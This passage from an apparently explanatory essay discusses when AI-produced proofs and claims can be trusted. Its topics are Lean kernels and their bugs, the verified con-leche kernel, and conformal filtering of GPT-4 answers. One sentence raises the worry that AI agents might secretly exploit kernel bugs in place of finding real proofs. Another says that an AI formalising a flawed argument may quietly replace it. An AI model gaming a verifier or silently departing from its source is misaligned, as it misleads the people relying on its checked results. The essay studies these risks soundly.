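A formal proof also doesn't certify the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in ordinary language. An AI translating a flawed argument may quietly replace it with a sound one, because its task is to write code that compiles. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it. But if the formal statement is right, the theorem is true regardless of the written argument.

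Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because the prose can be ambiguous. As with the diagonalisation argument, ruling out a method that always works doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is itself a program and can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel, both accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

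According to De Moura's postmortem, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but had a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, but Kumar had used the older version. Someone reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the report.

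In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) responded to this with scepticism about independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared carrying extra proof data for them to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. A second kernel therefore adds protection, though a proof designed to fool both can still get through.

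*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Con-ron, a version in another programming language, guards against compiler bugs. Anyone who distrusts everything a next-token predictor writes would therefore have to reject one of the most carefully checked proof checkers available.

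In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he published it. Breitner also considers the worry that AI agents might secretly exploit kernel bugs instead of finding real proofs, though he had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Filtering claims to reach a chosen error rate

No kernel can check a biography or an answer about medicine. But a developer can still guarantee an error rate for such answers, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 as follows:

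1. GPT-4 answers a question, and a further prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. The most promising method generated five more answers and counted how many of them contained the claim.
3. The software removes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote a short biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filter kept his work for *The Globe and Mail* but removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations.

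To choose the threshold, people first check all the claims in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, they record the highest score that any false claim received, because the threshold has to be above that score to remove every falsehood. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the developer will accept a 10% error rate. The threshold's position in the list of recorded scores, from smallest to largest, is

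(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. When the result isn't a whole number, it is rounded up.

The answer to a user's new question has its own highest-scoring false claim, although nobody knows which claim that is. An answer with no false claims counts as having the lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. If it takes one of the lowest 90, it falls below the threshold and the filter removes every false claim. The shortened answer therefore has a 90% chance of being entirely correct.

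This proof doesn't depend on how GPT-4 works or what its developers trained it to do, so premise 2 fails here as well. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would have to discard far more true claims. With 99 calibration answers, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1%, and guaranteeing 0.1% would require 999.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. The approximate results, using the score based on five extra answers, were:

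| Task | Entirely correct before | Entirely correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | One half |
| Questions from Google searches | 75% | 90% | One quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | One tenth |

Like any system that can abstain, a statistical filter makes answers more reliable by omitting claims, and it omits the most where the model knows least. An answer with every claim removed also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that users will get anything useful. A misconception that the model repeats in all its answers is especially hard to filter out, because it receives the top score. If more than a tenth of the calibration answers contained one, a filter with a 10% error rate would have to remove nearly everything.

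The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose 80% of users ask about celebrities and get entirely correct answers 98% of the time, while the other 20% ask about obscure people and get entirely correct answers only 58% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, as the theorem requires, but that figure would badly mislead someone researching a local official. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the threshold with only 25 answers, the measured rate varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. They expect this variation to shrink as the set grows.

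The most fragile assumption is that future questions resemble the calibration questions. The theorem no longer applies if people start asking about a new subject, or if the developer replaces the model without repeating the calibration. "Correct" here means judged correct by the people who checked the calibration answers, so any errors they missed go uncounted.

### Trusting the checker instead of the model

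A sceptic may fairly object that in all these cases people are trusting the kernel or the statistics, not the language model. But this supports only the claim that people shouldn't trust an assertion merely because a model made it, which is narrower than the original claim that they can never trust what a model asserts. De Moura would agree with the narrower claim, since he writes in a presentation that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics.

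Mathematicians treat one another in much the same way. No researcher can verify every result, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean eases it by checking proofs, so people can build on a stranger's theorems without knowing whether the stranger is careful or honest. A checked proof also partly answers Flenady and Sparrow's worry that a machine cannot take on a duty to back up its assertions, because anyone can inspect the reasons even if no one has taken on that duty.

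The objection is stronger where nothing has checked the model's work. If the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, a reader who skips the statement is still relying on the model. So is someone who reads only the model's plain-language summary of a theorem. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to accept a job, have neither a formal statement to prove nor a set of answers that people have already marked as right or wrong.
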